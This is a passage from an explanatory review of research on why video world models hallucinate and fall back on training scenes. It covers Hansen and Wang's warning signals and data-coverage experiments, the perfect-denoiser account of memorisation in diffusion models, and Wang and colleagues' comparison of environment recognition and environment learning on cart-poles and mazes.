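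Further training on the new tasks helps separate the two parts. These rows show what happened when Hansen and Wang trained the model on 50 recordings of random actions per task, starting from a version that had already received extra training with even sampling across tasks.

| Parts trained on the new tasks | Tokenizer accuracy | ΔPSNR | Shuffling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 1.29 |
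| Dynamics model | 17.2 dB | −11.3 dB | 1.73 |
| Tokenizer and dynamics model | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 2.00 |

Training only the dynamics model on the new tasks restored much of its response to commands, but the pictures stayed nearly as bad as before. They recovered only when the tokenizer was also trained on those tasks. In this model, the tokenizer loses the look and layout of the new scene, and the dynamics model separately loses much of its response to the user's commands.

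### Three warning signals

A user of a world model usually has no true future frame to compare with. Hansen and Wang therefore looked for signs of trouble that the model can compute by itself. Write $\hat z$ for a predicted code, $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder. In simplified form, and leaving out normalisation, the ideas behind the three signals are

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - E(D(\hat z)) \rVert, \qquad u_f = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lVert v_{k+1} - v_k \rVert, \qquad u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2.$$

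The tokenizer residual $u_r$ measures how much a predicted code changes when it passes through the tokenizer again. A code similar to those common in the tokenizer's training should come back almost unchanged.

Flow instability, $u_f$, concerns the eight steps in which this model turns noise into a frame. At step $k$, the network moves the code in direction $v_k$. If the network predicts the final code with high confidence, this direction should stay roughly the same throughout.

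The inter-seed variance $u_s$ measures how far $N$ predictions $\hat z^{(i)}$ of the same frame, each generated from different noise, spread around their average $\bar z$. A large spread can mean that the model hasn't learned what comes next, or that several outcomes are possible.

All three signals track rollout quality closely. Their rank correlation with ΔPSNR is about −0.80, so a higher signal goes with a worse rollout. Hansen and Wang also checked how well the signals pick out failing tasks, using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The signals scored between 0.87 and 0.89 for ignored actions and between 0.92 and 0.94 for divergent scenes.

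Those results are less impressive for divergence than they look, because the amount of movement in a scene, which doesn't measure the model's confidence, scored 0.927, slightly better than the tokenizer residual's 0.919. The signals had a clearer advantage over movement for ignored actions, where movement scored 0.80.

The AUROC figures also come from new recordings of the 200 training tasks, not from new environments. The tokenizer residual did rise in new environments, from 1.3 on the ten seen tasks to 3.9 on the unseen ones, but it could in principle miss a complete fallback to training data. If the code describes a training maze, the decoder produces a familiar image and the encoder recovers the code correctly, so the residual stays low. The inter-seed variance would also be low if the model produced the same training maze every time. Comparing the decoded starting image with the original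 would reveal such a substitution.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns more generally that a model's reported confidence can fail to match its errors, especially in situations that the data represents poorly. Alrasheed and colleagues train a separate network on real transitions to judge whether a predicted state could follow from the current one, so they don't rely on the world model's own confidence. The network's AUROC reached 0.80 in two navigation environments, one of them a maze. It could also identify which parts of the picture were wrong.

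### Even sampling and fifty recordings

Hansen and Wang's least demanding remedy is to sample every task equally during training, which requires no new data. By default, training draws frames at random, so tasks with many frames dominate. Equal sampling raises the 20 smallest tasks' share of training examples from 0.7% to 10%.

Both parts of the model were trained for another 30,000 steps each, with even sampling for the tokenizer, the dynamics model or both. On the 200 training tasks, even sampling raised the shuffling ratio by 0.27 when used for the dynamics model alone and by 0.02 when used for the tokenizer alone. The dynamics model received the same number of extra steps in each case, so the gain came from the sampling. Even sampling for both parts improved rollouts by 0.88 dB over the original model.

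Sampling tasks evenly gives the model more practice with rare ones, but the tokenizer still doesn't train on mazes that are missing from the data. On the unseen tasks, frame reconstruction accuracy fell slightly, from 17.4 to 17.2 dB. The shuffling ratio improved from 1.12 to 1.29, so the model's better use of commands carried over to some extent.

Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories for each new task and fine-tuned the model on them, together with 50 from each of ten old tasks. They compared several ways of collecting the data, including one that used the tokenizer residual as a measure of curiosity. In that method, a planner chose actions predicted to lead to a high residual. This gathers examples where the model is weak, without requiring a skilled player or a reward for solving the task.

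Fine-tuning works well, but after 50 recordings the maze is part of the training distribution. Good predictions are then evidence that the model adapts quickly, not that it can handle unfamiliar mazes.

### Planning with bad pictures

Hansen and Wang also tested whether the model was useful for choosing actions. Their planner generates 32 candidate sequences of 32 actions, uses the world model to predict the reward from each, and generates its next candidates close to the best ones. After three rounds, it carries out 16 actions in the real simulator and plans again. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the ten unseen tasks.

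| Fine-tuning data | ΔPSNR | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Skilled programs | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Acting at random, without any model, scored 0.118. The model without fine-tuning more than doubled that, although its pictures of these tasks were terrible.

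Planning can work even when the decoded frames are poor, because the planner uses rewards predicted from the network's internal features, not from the frames. It only has to rank some useful action sequence above the others. If the model gets a maze's walls wrong but the player and goal right, it still has information about the direction of the goal. Replanning from a new real frame every 16 steps also limits the damage from a bad prediction.

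Other experiments support this. Maes and colleagues compared successful and failed plans in Push-T and found that the model's prediction errors for the two groups largely overlapped. Nam and colleagues note that a planner can succeed with an inaccurate model in free space, where there are often many routes to the goal, but that pushing an object allows fewer mistakes.

The score of 0.276 has another possible explanation. The planner starts its search from the suggestions of a small policy, trained alongside the world model to imitate the recorded actions and guided by a written instruction for the task. Some of the advantage over random actions may come from this policy rather than from any prediction about the new scene. Running the policy without the planner would show how much, but the paper's tables don't include this test.

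Fine-tuning on random data had an odder result, improving the rollouts by 15 dB but lowering the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang argue that random actions don't guarantee broad coverage and that a task's goal occupies only a small part of what can happen. For instance, a random player in a maze may spend most of its time near the start, so the model's pictures of that area would improve but it would learn little about reaching the goal.

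The imitation policy could contribute here too. If fine-tuning also trained it on the new recordings, random data would have taught it to suggest actions that average out to zero, and recordings without actions would have taught it to stand still. The model fine-tuned on recordings without actions had the lowest planning score of all the fine-tuned models.

But the drop may be chance. Each score is an average over 30 episodes, three on each of ten tasks. With an average near 0.25, the standard error from variation between episodes could be as large as 0.08, which is more than the drop of 0.05. The difference of 0.04 between curiosity and skilled play may also be chance. The difference between 0.276 and 0.118 is less likely to be, though chance can't be ruled out there either.

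### Is missing coverage the cause?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, meaning how densely the recordings sample situations and actions. Their best evidence is the sampling experiment, because it changed which examples the model trained on while keeping the amount of training fixed.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) independently tests the same idea by training the same dynamics model on two datasets, each with 200 expert demonstrations and 1,000 further episodes. In one dataset, the further episodes came from an earlier version of a robot's control program, whose behaviour was more varied. In the other, they came from the final version. Training on the more varied data gave lower errors on held-out episodes at every prediction distance in both tasks. Both runs used the same frozen encoder, so the improvement came from the dynamics model. However,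 the held-out episodes came from versions of the same program on the same tasks, so the test did not measure performance in new places.

The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly any learned model will improve after training on the environment used to test it. The recovery shows that adding the missing data was enough to repair the model, but a different model might have needed less of it. Nam and colleagues argue that covering every combination of situations and actions is neither realistic nor necessary.

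Some of Hansen and Wang's results also complicate the conclusion. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted failure, with AUROCs of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergence. Frame counts are a crude measure of coverage, since a simple task may need few frames and a thousand similar frames add little. Nearest-neighbour distance, a more direct measure of coverage, did better, at 0.81 and 0.73. The model's own warning signals predicted both failures better still, but they measure how unsettled its predictions are, and missing data is only one possible cause of that.

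Hansen and Wang acknowledge that they studied one fairly small model on simulated tasks, and that their findings may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view. The tokenizer result is the least likely to carry over to a model built on broad video, because Wan copied the unseen tasks so well.

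## Why do the errors lead back to training content?

Gaps in training coverage explain why a world model makes mistakes in an unfamiliar place, but not why so many of those mistakes are clean pictures of somewhere else, such as the training maze that Hansen and Wang's tokenizer drew in place of a new one. A network without useful information could just as well produce static. For diffusion models, how they learn to remove noise explains much of this, and the effect is easiest to see in a hypothetical model that removes noise perfectly.

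### The perfect denoiser

Suppose a training set contains $n$ pictures, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. In each round, the training program picks one at random and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to get a noisy picture $y$. The network predicts the original picture from $y$, and the program scores the prediction by squared error. Dividing the mixture $x_\tau$ described earlier by $\tau$ gives a noisy input of the same form, the clean code plus noise with $\sigma = (1-\tau)/\tau$.

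The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible originals given $y$, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) set out in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. Every training picture is equally likely at the outset, and the noise turns $x_i$ into $y$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. By Bayes' rule, the perfect denoiser is therefore

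$$D(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

A training set might contain just two one-pixel pictures, with values 0 and 10. A noisy input of 6 would then be 6 away from the first picture and 4 away from the second.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
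| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 10.0 |

When there is a lot of noise, either example could have produced the input, so the output is a compromise between the two. As the noise falls, the small difference in their distances from the input starts to determine the output, which shifts abruptly to the nearer example.

Generation starts at a high noise level and lowers it step by step, each time moving the sample towards $D(y)$. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a positive feedback loop. As the sample approaches one training picture, that picture's weight grows, which pulls the sample closer still. In the example, the sample ends at 0 or 10 and never at 7.

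The weights add up to 1 whatever the input is, so the formula cannot reject every example. An input of 40 is far from both examples, but at $\sigma = 1$ the output is still 10. A perfect denoiser would turn any unfamiliar picture into a sharp training picture.

### Why trained networks also make new pictures

If real networks matched this formula, image generators could only reproduce their training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, a collection of face photographs, then generating images from both networks with the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 pictures per subset, each network produced near-copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training picture but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the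 pictures in their own subsets.

Whether a network copies its training data also depends on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted an output as memorised if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters generated good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures it had. Copying began much later, after roughly 300 steps per training picture, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000.

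Larger training sets delay copying even when each picture appears as often as it would in a smaller set. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set in every step. They think the delay occurs because neural networks learn smooth functions first, while the perfect denoiser's output changes abruptly at low noise. In the two-pixel example at $\sigma = 1$, the perfect output climbs from 1.2 to 8.8 as the input moves from 4.8 to 5.2. A network takes a long time to learn such steep changes, and larger training sets create more of them.

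A smoother function can produce outputs that fall between the training examples. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows this mathematically for training points spaced along a line, where smoothing the perfect solution makes the generated points fill the gaps. That would allow an output of 7 in the example, but it gives no reason to expect 40.

Kamb and Ganguli instead attribute new pictures to the structure of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Such a network calculates how to change each pixel from a small surrounding patch, and it applies the same rule everywhere. They worked out the best possible denoiser under those two restrictions. It has the same form as the perfect denoiser, but it compares patches instead of whole pictures, so different parts of one output can come from different training pictures.

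The simplest case has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The perfect denoiser can return only those two. A denoiser that works on three-by-three-pixel patches can generate a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli then compared the outputs of their formula with those of trained networks, pixel by pixel, using the same starting noise for both. For the best network on each of four sets of small images, the formula accounted for about 94 to 96% of the variation in a typical output. It also reproduced a familiar fault, trousers with three legs, which arises because distant parts of the picture no longer influence each other late in the process. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the formula accounted for only 77%, compared with 48% for the perfect denoiser.

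World models usually have attention and work on compressed codes, so the patch formula won't predict their frames. But the general idea behind it fits GameNGen's success with new arrangements of *Doom* walls and doors.

These results concern new images of the same kind as the training images. The two networks trained on 100,000 faces agreed because both had learned what faces look like in general, but the experiment gives no evidence that either would preserve a photograph of a corridor. A world model can therefore avoid copying individual training frames and still turn every scene into the kind of place it was trained on.

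Even on familiar kinds of data, a model can start to rely on individual training examples before its test error stops falling. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 faces and generated images from each using identical noise. As training went on, the networks' outputs first became more alike, then diverged and took on features of each network's own training pictures, while the error on unseen faces was still falling. Outright copies remained below 0.1%. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that networks learn coarse structure almost independently of the particular sample, but rely increasingly on individual examples for fine detail. A falling test error therefore doesn't rule out this reliance.

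### Copied scenes and copied movements in video

A video model can copy what a scene looks like, how it moves, or both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*. They counted appearance as memorised if any generated frame closely matched a training frame, and motion as memorised if it matched a training video's motion over three consecutive pairs of frames. They excluded still scenes and simple camera pans, which many videos share.

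| Model | Memorised content | Memorised movement |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18% | 33% |
| LaVie | 20% | 25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 4% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 4% | 23% |
| RaMViD | 45% | 24% |

The first four models generate video from text, and Chen and colleagues prompted them with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in the training data. The figures for these four models are therefore much higher than an ordinary user would see. RaMViD takes no prompt, so the choice of captions can't explain its 45%, but it learned from a much smaller dataset.

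*VidLeaks* (2026) found that when text-to-video models generated several videos from the same caption, the scenes unfolded more similarly if the matching video had been in the training data. A model can thus tend to make a scene unfold the same way without reproducing the training video's pixels, and a test that only looks for copied frames would miss this.

World models may be more prone to copying because their input is so specific. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) trained an image generator on 50,000 small pictures, each with its own label. More than 95% of the outputs were copies of those pictures, far more than without labels. A world model's context is a little like a unique label, since hardly any two stretches of video are identical. But the labels carried no information about the pictures, whereas similar contexts usually have similar continuations, so a world model can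 gain from learning what they have in common.

### What the training loss leaves open

The perfect denoiser can't fully explain fallback in a world model, because the starting image doesn't enter the model as the noisy picture $y$. The model receives it as context $c$ and generates the next frame from fresh noise. For training pairs of a context $c_i$ and a next frame $x_i$, the loss at one noise level is

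$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\lVert x_i - D(x_i + \sigma\varepsilon,\; c_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If every context is unique, the perfect solution is simple: for context $c_i$, output $x_i$ regardless of the noise. But the sum contains only contexts from the training data. For any other context, the network could output anything without changing the loss.

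Suppose a camera stands still and each scene is a single number. The training data contain a context of 0 followed by 0, and a context of 10 followed by 10. Given a new context of 14, the rule "repeat the context" outputs 14 and preserves the scene, while the rule "output the nearest training frame" outputs 10 and falls back on the training data. Both rules have zero training loss, so the outcome depends on which one the network's design and training make easier to learn.

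Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* that a network can fit its training examples exactly and still produce something different for a new context between the training ones, because it tends to learn functions that change smoothly with the context. Under the conditions of their theory, the network combines the denoising directions it learned for nearby training contexts. They found the predicted side effects in networks that generated digits, clothing and paths through a maze, and neither larger networks nor more data removed them.

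If a world model does the same, it will respond to an unfamiliar starting image by combining what followed similar-looking training scenes. An even mixture would probably look blurred, while a mixture dominated by one scene would look like that scene. The second case amounts to environment recognition, in which a model uses the context to identify a training environment and predicts from that. However, Pfrommer and colleagues worked with small images and simple conditions, not with video in which most of the next frame can be copied from the last. Where copying is easy to learn, smoothness may favour keeping the new scene.

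### How a rollout could drift towards the typical

In a rollout, each generated frame joins the context for the next, so even a slight pull towards the training data can repeat many times. If every frame loses 5% of whatever still distinguishes the scene from a typical training scene, a fraction $0.95^t$ remains after $t$ frames, which is about half after 14 frames and less than 5% after 60. At ten frames per second, nearly all of this difference would disappear in six seconds without any visible jump. The starting image can counteract the loss while it remains in the context, but with a context as short as Genie's it soon drops out.

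An experiment with an image generator gives some reason to expect errors to lead back to training content. *From Gist to Verbatim* (Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues, 2026) kept the generator's weights fixed and trained only a small input signal to make it reproduce one chosen picture. The signal typically took about 21 times as many training steps to capture the picture's exact appearance as to capture its general content, such as the kind of animal. For pictures very unlike the generator's training data, the early stage of capturing general content could weaken or disappear.

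Saglietti and colleagues offer a simplified model that could explain their results, though they don't claim to have shown that it does. If a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of the generator's outputs, its response to a weak push is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a feature in half the outputs and about 0.01 for one in a hundred, so the same push moves the common feature about 25 times as much. In a world model, the context would supply the push, and it would have to be much stronger to maintain an unusual layout than a common one such as a corridor.

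Training world models to run fast can add to the effect. Many real-time models learn to match the output distribution of a slower teacher model, and *BAgger* (2025) notes that this kind of training favours the most common outputs and can suppress diversity.

Other feedback loops do lose the information they started with. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), one model drew a picture from a description and another described the picture, over and over. After 100 rounds, 700 runs from varied prompts had ended in 12 groups of motifs, including stormy lighthouses and gothic cathedrals. Neither model received any further training, so the drift came from the loop. But each short description discards most of the picture's layout, and in tests with several pairs of models, the choice of describing model affected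 the drift far more than the choice of image generator. A world model passes on the frames themselves, so it should lose information about its starting point much more slowly.

*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) treats these feedback loops as Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. An ergodic chain settles into the same distribution wherever it starts. In one experiment, a fixed generator repeatedly received features extracted from its own last picture. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable for many rounds, while photographs kept only rough signs of their category and became tangled objects. Another loop, which translated pictures back and forth between horses and zebras, settled into several separate end states. A feedback loop can therefore lose the information in its starting image without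 ending in a believable training scene.

### Telling this drift from accumulated error

Ordinary accumulation of error, as in GameNGen before its noise training, also comes from feeding a model's outputs back in as inputs. *Clean Forcing* (2026) puts the total error over $K$ chunks of video on the order of $K^2$ times the error per chunk, because an early mistake affects every later chunk. Doubling the length of a rollout would then roughly quadruple the total error.

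Fallback moves generated frames closer to the training data, whereas accumulated error moves them away from it. Accumulated error can also drift in a consistent direction, so consistent drift alone isn't enough to identify fallback. *LongForcing* (2026) measured late drift in 20 generated videos and found that their codes shifted in a shared direction. The drifted frames had oversaturated colours and fine-grained artefacts, and they resembled each other but not good training video.

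A useful test would therefore measure how far a rollout gets from its starting layout and from the nearest training frames. The first distance should grow while the second shrinks if the model is falling back on its training data, whereas both should grow if errors are accumulating. The test still needs the control run from a familiar image, and newly invented rooms don't count as fallback.

The design used by Kadkhodaie et al. and Garnier-Brun et al. suggests a stronger test. Researchers could train two copies of a world model on different sets of places, such as brick mazes and hedge mazes, and start both from the same unfamiliar picture with the same actions and noise. If one rollout turns to brick and the other to hedge, the training data determined the change. If both oversaturate in the same way, accumulated error is the more likely cause. Splitting one dataset at random wouldn't work,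 because with enough data both copies would learn the same typical place.

Another useful test would give the model real frames of the unfamiliar place as context at every step, instead of feeding its own predictions back in. If the model still replaces the scene in a single prediction, that feedback isn't needed to explain the failure. If the scene persists with real frames but slowly changes in a rollout, the feedback is responsible. The gradual drift in Navigation World Models looks like the second case, but Bar and colleagues' description of it isn't enough to confirm this.

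The distinction between accumulated error and fallback matters because their remedies can conflict. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) found that more training data alone did not make models more resistant to accumulated error, though it might well reduce fallback by making more places familiar. Training against accumulated error can erase unusual details, as it did with small edits in GameNGen. *LongForcing*'s model can keep generating for 24 hours, but a model could do that even if it had replaced its starting scene in the first minute.

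## When does a model learn a new map, and when does it match it to an old one?

The training loss doesn't determine whether a network keeps an unfamiliar scene or swaps it for a familiar one, so something else about the training must. Two candidates are the number of different places in the data and the time each recording spends in one place. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied both while keeping the total number of frames fixed. They also gave their models up to 10,000 frames from a new maze, rather than only a starting image, before the model had to predict the next frame.

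### Two ways to use the context

Wang and colleagues split the model's input into two parts. The query $q_t$ holds the latest observations and actions, which show where the player is. The context $C_T$ is a longer record of $T$ steps in the same environment, which shows what the environment is like.

In environment recognition, the model uses that record to pick out a training environment:

$$p_{\text{rec}}(o_{t+1}\mid q_t, C_T) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} p(e \mid q_t, C_T)\; p_e(o_{t+1}\mid q_t).$$

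Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments, and the network's weights hold a separate predictor $p_e$ for each one. The context affects only the first factor, the probability that the model is in environment $e$. As with the perfect denoiser, these probabilities add up to 1 for any input. The model therefore predicts a new maze as a blend of old mazes or, if one of them has nearly all the probability, as that old maze. More context shifts probability towards the old maze that fits best, but it can't add a wall that none of the old mazes has.

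In environment learning, the prediction comes from the record itself:

$$p_{\text{learn}}(o_{t+1}\mid q_t, C_T) = \frac{p(q_t, o_{t+1}\mid C_T)}{p(q_t \mid C_T)}.$$

The model sets the probability of an observation to the share of past occasions on which that observation followed the same action in the same situation. If the player has turned right at a junction ten times and met a brick wall nine times, the model gives the wall a probability of 0.9. The network learns in training how to work out the map from such a record.

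Taken literally, the second formula gives zero divided by zero for a junction the player has never visited, so a real network has to generalise or invent an output. When the network has only a single starting image, it has to do this for nearly everything in the environment.

### Two bounds on the error

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of each method in a new environment. They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If the model gives a door 70% and a wall 30% when the truth is 50% each, the distance is 0.2. In slightly condensed notation, the limits are

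$$\text{TV}_{\text{rec}} \le \min\!\left[\frac{\alpha\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; D\right] + B, \qquad \text{TV}_{\text{learn}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

$B$ is the best-matching error, the distance between the new environment and the closest one the model knows. It doesn't depend on $T$, so adding context doesn't reduce it.

The fraction in the brackets accounts for the risk of picking the wrong training environment. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the context gets longer. The factor $\alpha$ is large when two environments differ sharply but only in a few places, like two mazes with one wall moved, because most of the context then fits both. $D$ is the largest distance between any two training environments, so it limits the error from confusing them.

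The limit for learning depends on the numbers of possible observations $|O|$, states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, because a more complex place takes longer to learn. The limit holds with probability $1-\delta$ and shrinks with the square root of the context length.

Suppose the best-matching error is 0.2, the risk of picking the wrong environment is negligible, and the error limit for learning is $4/\sqrt{T}$. After 100 steps, the limit is 0.4 for learning and 0.2 for recognition. The two are equal at $T = 400$, and by 1,600 steps the limit for learning has fallen to 0.1. If denser training data cut the best-matching error to 0.02, the limits would not be equal until 40,000 steps, so wide data can make recognition good enough for a long time.

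That crossover applies to a new environment, but the network comes to use one method or the other in the training environments, where the best-matching error is close to zero. There, until the cap $D$ takes effect, both limits shrink at the same rate as the context grows, so its length doesn't affect which is lower. With $\alpha = 2$, learning has the lower limit only if there are more than seven training environments. A model trained on five may still be matching after 10,000 steps in a new environment, even though learning would work better by then. If the training environments are all alike, neither method helps much, because one predictor fits them all.

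The proof assumes a finite number of states, observations and actions, perfect knowledge of the current state, and a context that samples every combination of state and action evenly. Someone walking through a maze doesn't sample it evenly. The proof also assumes that recognition settles on the single most likely training environment. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues further assume that the model "chooses" the method whose limit on error is lower, but that method's actual error may not be lower.

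The limit for learning also holds only above a minimum context length, which the example ignored:

$$T > 4\,|S|^2|A|^2\log(4|S||A|/\delta).$$

For a fully visible grid with 100 positions and four moves, and $\delta = 0.1$, this minimum is about six million steps, and the limit is still 0.33 at that point. The mazes in the experiments are more complex, and the contexts are much shorter. The theorem suggests which changes to the data should favour learning, but we can't use it to predict how well a model will do in a maze.

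### Four cart-poles or eight thousand

Wang and colleagues first tried this on cart-poles, a standard control problem where a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The model receives a few numbers describing the cart and pole, not pictures. The cart-poles differ in gravity, cart mass, pole mass and pole length, so the rules of motion are the unfamiliar part.

Every training set had 25.6 million steps. One came from a single cart-pole, and three came from 4, 16 and 8,000 cart-poles drawn from a wide range of settings. A fifth set came from 8,000 cart-poles with settings close to the standard ones.

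The models trained on one or four cart-poles predicted only familiar ones well. The model trained on 16 varied cart-poles did about as well as the one trained on 8,000 similar ones, so variety made up for having 500 times fewer cart-poles. Both did far worse than the model trained on 8,000 varied cart-poles, but that model needed more context and did better than the four-cart-pole model only after more than ten steps. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* reports that agents that learn by trial and error may likewise need more varied tasks and longer adaptation to generalise more widely.

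The most direct check on the theorem used 130 new cart-poles. Wang and colleagues predicted each one using the true physics of each training cart-pole in turn, and kept the smallest error. A model that picks a single training environment can't be expected to do better than this. The highest errors of the model trained on four cart-poles were close to this smallest error, and errors fell below it as the number of training environments grew.

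A model that predicts a new environment better than the best-matching training environment would is doing more than picking one old environment, but it may still be blending several. A cart-pole's motion changes smoothly with gravity and pole length, so an average of similar cart-poles could predict a new one quite well. Mazes are a better test because the average of two mazes usually isn't a maze.

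Longer training can push a model back towards recognising old environments instead of learning new ones. An early version of the model trained on four cart-poles did worse than the finished one on those four but considerably better on new ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the network relies on the context early in training because its weights are still unreliable, and stops doing so once it has memorised the four environments.

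Other recent work fits this. *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) trained a model to predict where a ball goes after hitting a wall, when four positions are possible. In a single run of one version, doubling the number of training steps raised the share of samples that repeated the outcome recorded in training from 66% to 92%, while the model's coverage of the possible outcomes in new situations fell from 0.52 to 0.38. In the grid world of *Scaling to Adapt*, the error of the predicted codes on new pairs of mechanisms first fell and then rose as the computing budget grew, although the training error kept falling. The share of correct predictions stayed near 70%, so the damage was limited. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a theoretical study that doesn't concern world models, also finds that the test error rises during training when there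 are few training tasks and falls when there are many.

### The same number of frames, from 128 mazes or 32,000

In 2022, before today's video world models existed, Anand and colleagues used computer-generated levels to test an agent that planned with a learned model. Wang and colleagues' mazes closely resemble those that Pašukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner used in 2023 to test long-term memory.

Each maze has a 15-by-15 grid, and the player sees it in first person at 128 by 128 pixels. The walls, floors and ceilings use textures from a set of 87. Room height, corridor width, and the camera's height and viewing angle also vary. The recordings come from a program that follows the shortest paths, with random moves mixed in.

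Each of the four training sets contains 320 million frames, drawn from either 128 or 32,000 mazes in recordings of either 100 or 10,000 steps. Wang and colleagues built their own model, L2World, which compresses each frame into a single vector and updates a fixed-size memory, so a long context doesn't slow it down. They also retrained Navigation World Models, which had originally performed poorly in unfamiliar buildings, and the world-model part of Dreamer, an agent with a recurrent network.

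The table shows the accuracy of the predicted next frame in dB. "New" and "familiar" refer to the mazes. All the test recordings were new, including those from familiar mazes.

| Model | Training mazes | Steps per recording | New, 1 step of context | New, 10,000 steps | Familiar, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World | 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| L2World | 128 | 10,000 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 26.0 |
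| L2World | 32,000 | 100 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| L2World | 128 | 100 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Dreamer | 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 |
| Dreamer | 128 | 10,000 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 22.4 |
| Navigation World Models | 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 21.1 |

When trained on long recordings from 128 mazes, L2World does 4.5 dB worse in new mazes than in familiar ones. With 32,000 mazes, the gap shrinks to 0.4 dB. The typical pixel error in a new maze falls from about 21 levels out of 255 to about 15, though predictions in familiar mazes get slightly worse. Even 32,000 mazes are a tiny fraction of the possible wall arrangements, so they are unlikely to include a close match for a whole new maze. The small gap is therefore good evidence that the model learns at least part of the layout from the context.

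Training on many mazes wasn't enough by itself. L2World did worse in new mazes after training on short recordings (100 steps) of 32,000 mazes than on long recordings of 128 (20.3 dB against 21.5 dB). In a short recording, the player rarely has time to return to a place by another route, which is when a map helps most.

With one step of context, the closest condition in the table to starting from a single image, the model that ends up best in new mazes has the lowest score of the four L2World versions. It learned in training to use a long tour, which a single frame doesn't provide.

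Dreamer trained on 128 mazes is the only model in the table that gets worse in new mazes with more context, ending with a typical pixel error of about 54 levels. A model that grew more confident in a wrong match would get worse in this way, but an average score can't show whether its frames depicted a training maze. Dreamer reaches 22.1 dB when trained on 32,000 mazes, so the architecture is not the main cause.

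Navigation World Models was also trained on 32,000 mazes, but it uses only the last four frames. It scores 3.2 dB higher in familiar mazes than in new ones, so its weights seem to store information about particular mazes that it can retrieve from four frames. Its scores in familiar mazes vary between 19.2 and 22.3 dB across context lengths, even though it can't use the extra frames. Differences of a decibel or two in the table may therefore be noise.

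The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Navigation World Models. L2World predicts something close to an average of the possible frames, which tends to score better on PSNR, while Navigation World Models samples one sharp frame. Wang and colleagues say that Navigation World Models' frames have convincing textures and a plausible layout but don't match the real maze. Those frames might look better to a player than L2World's blurred ones, but they would be a worse guide to the maze.

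Training on many mazes helps L2World less in a rollout, where it predicts several steps ahead from its own outputs. In a separate run of the test with 10,000 steps of context, the version trained on 32,000 mazes was 3.3 dB better than the version trained on 128 when predicting one step ahead in new mazes, but 1.1 dB better in an eight-step rollout. Wang and colleagues show two failed rollouts in which blur seems to make the errors grow quickly.

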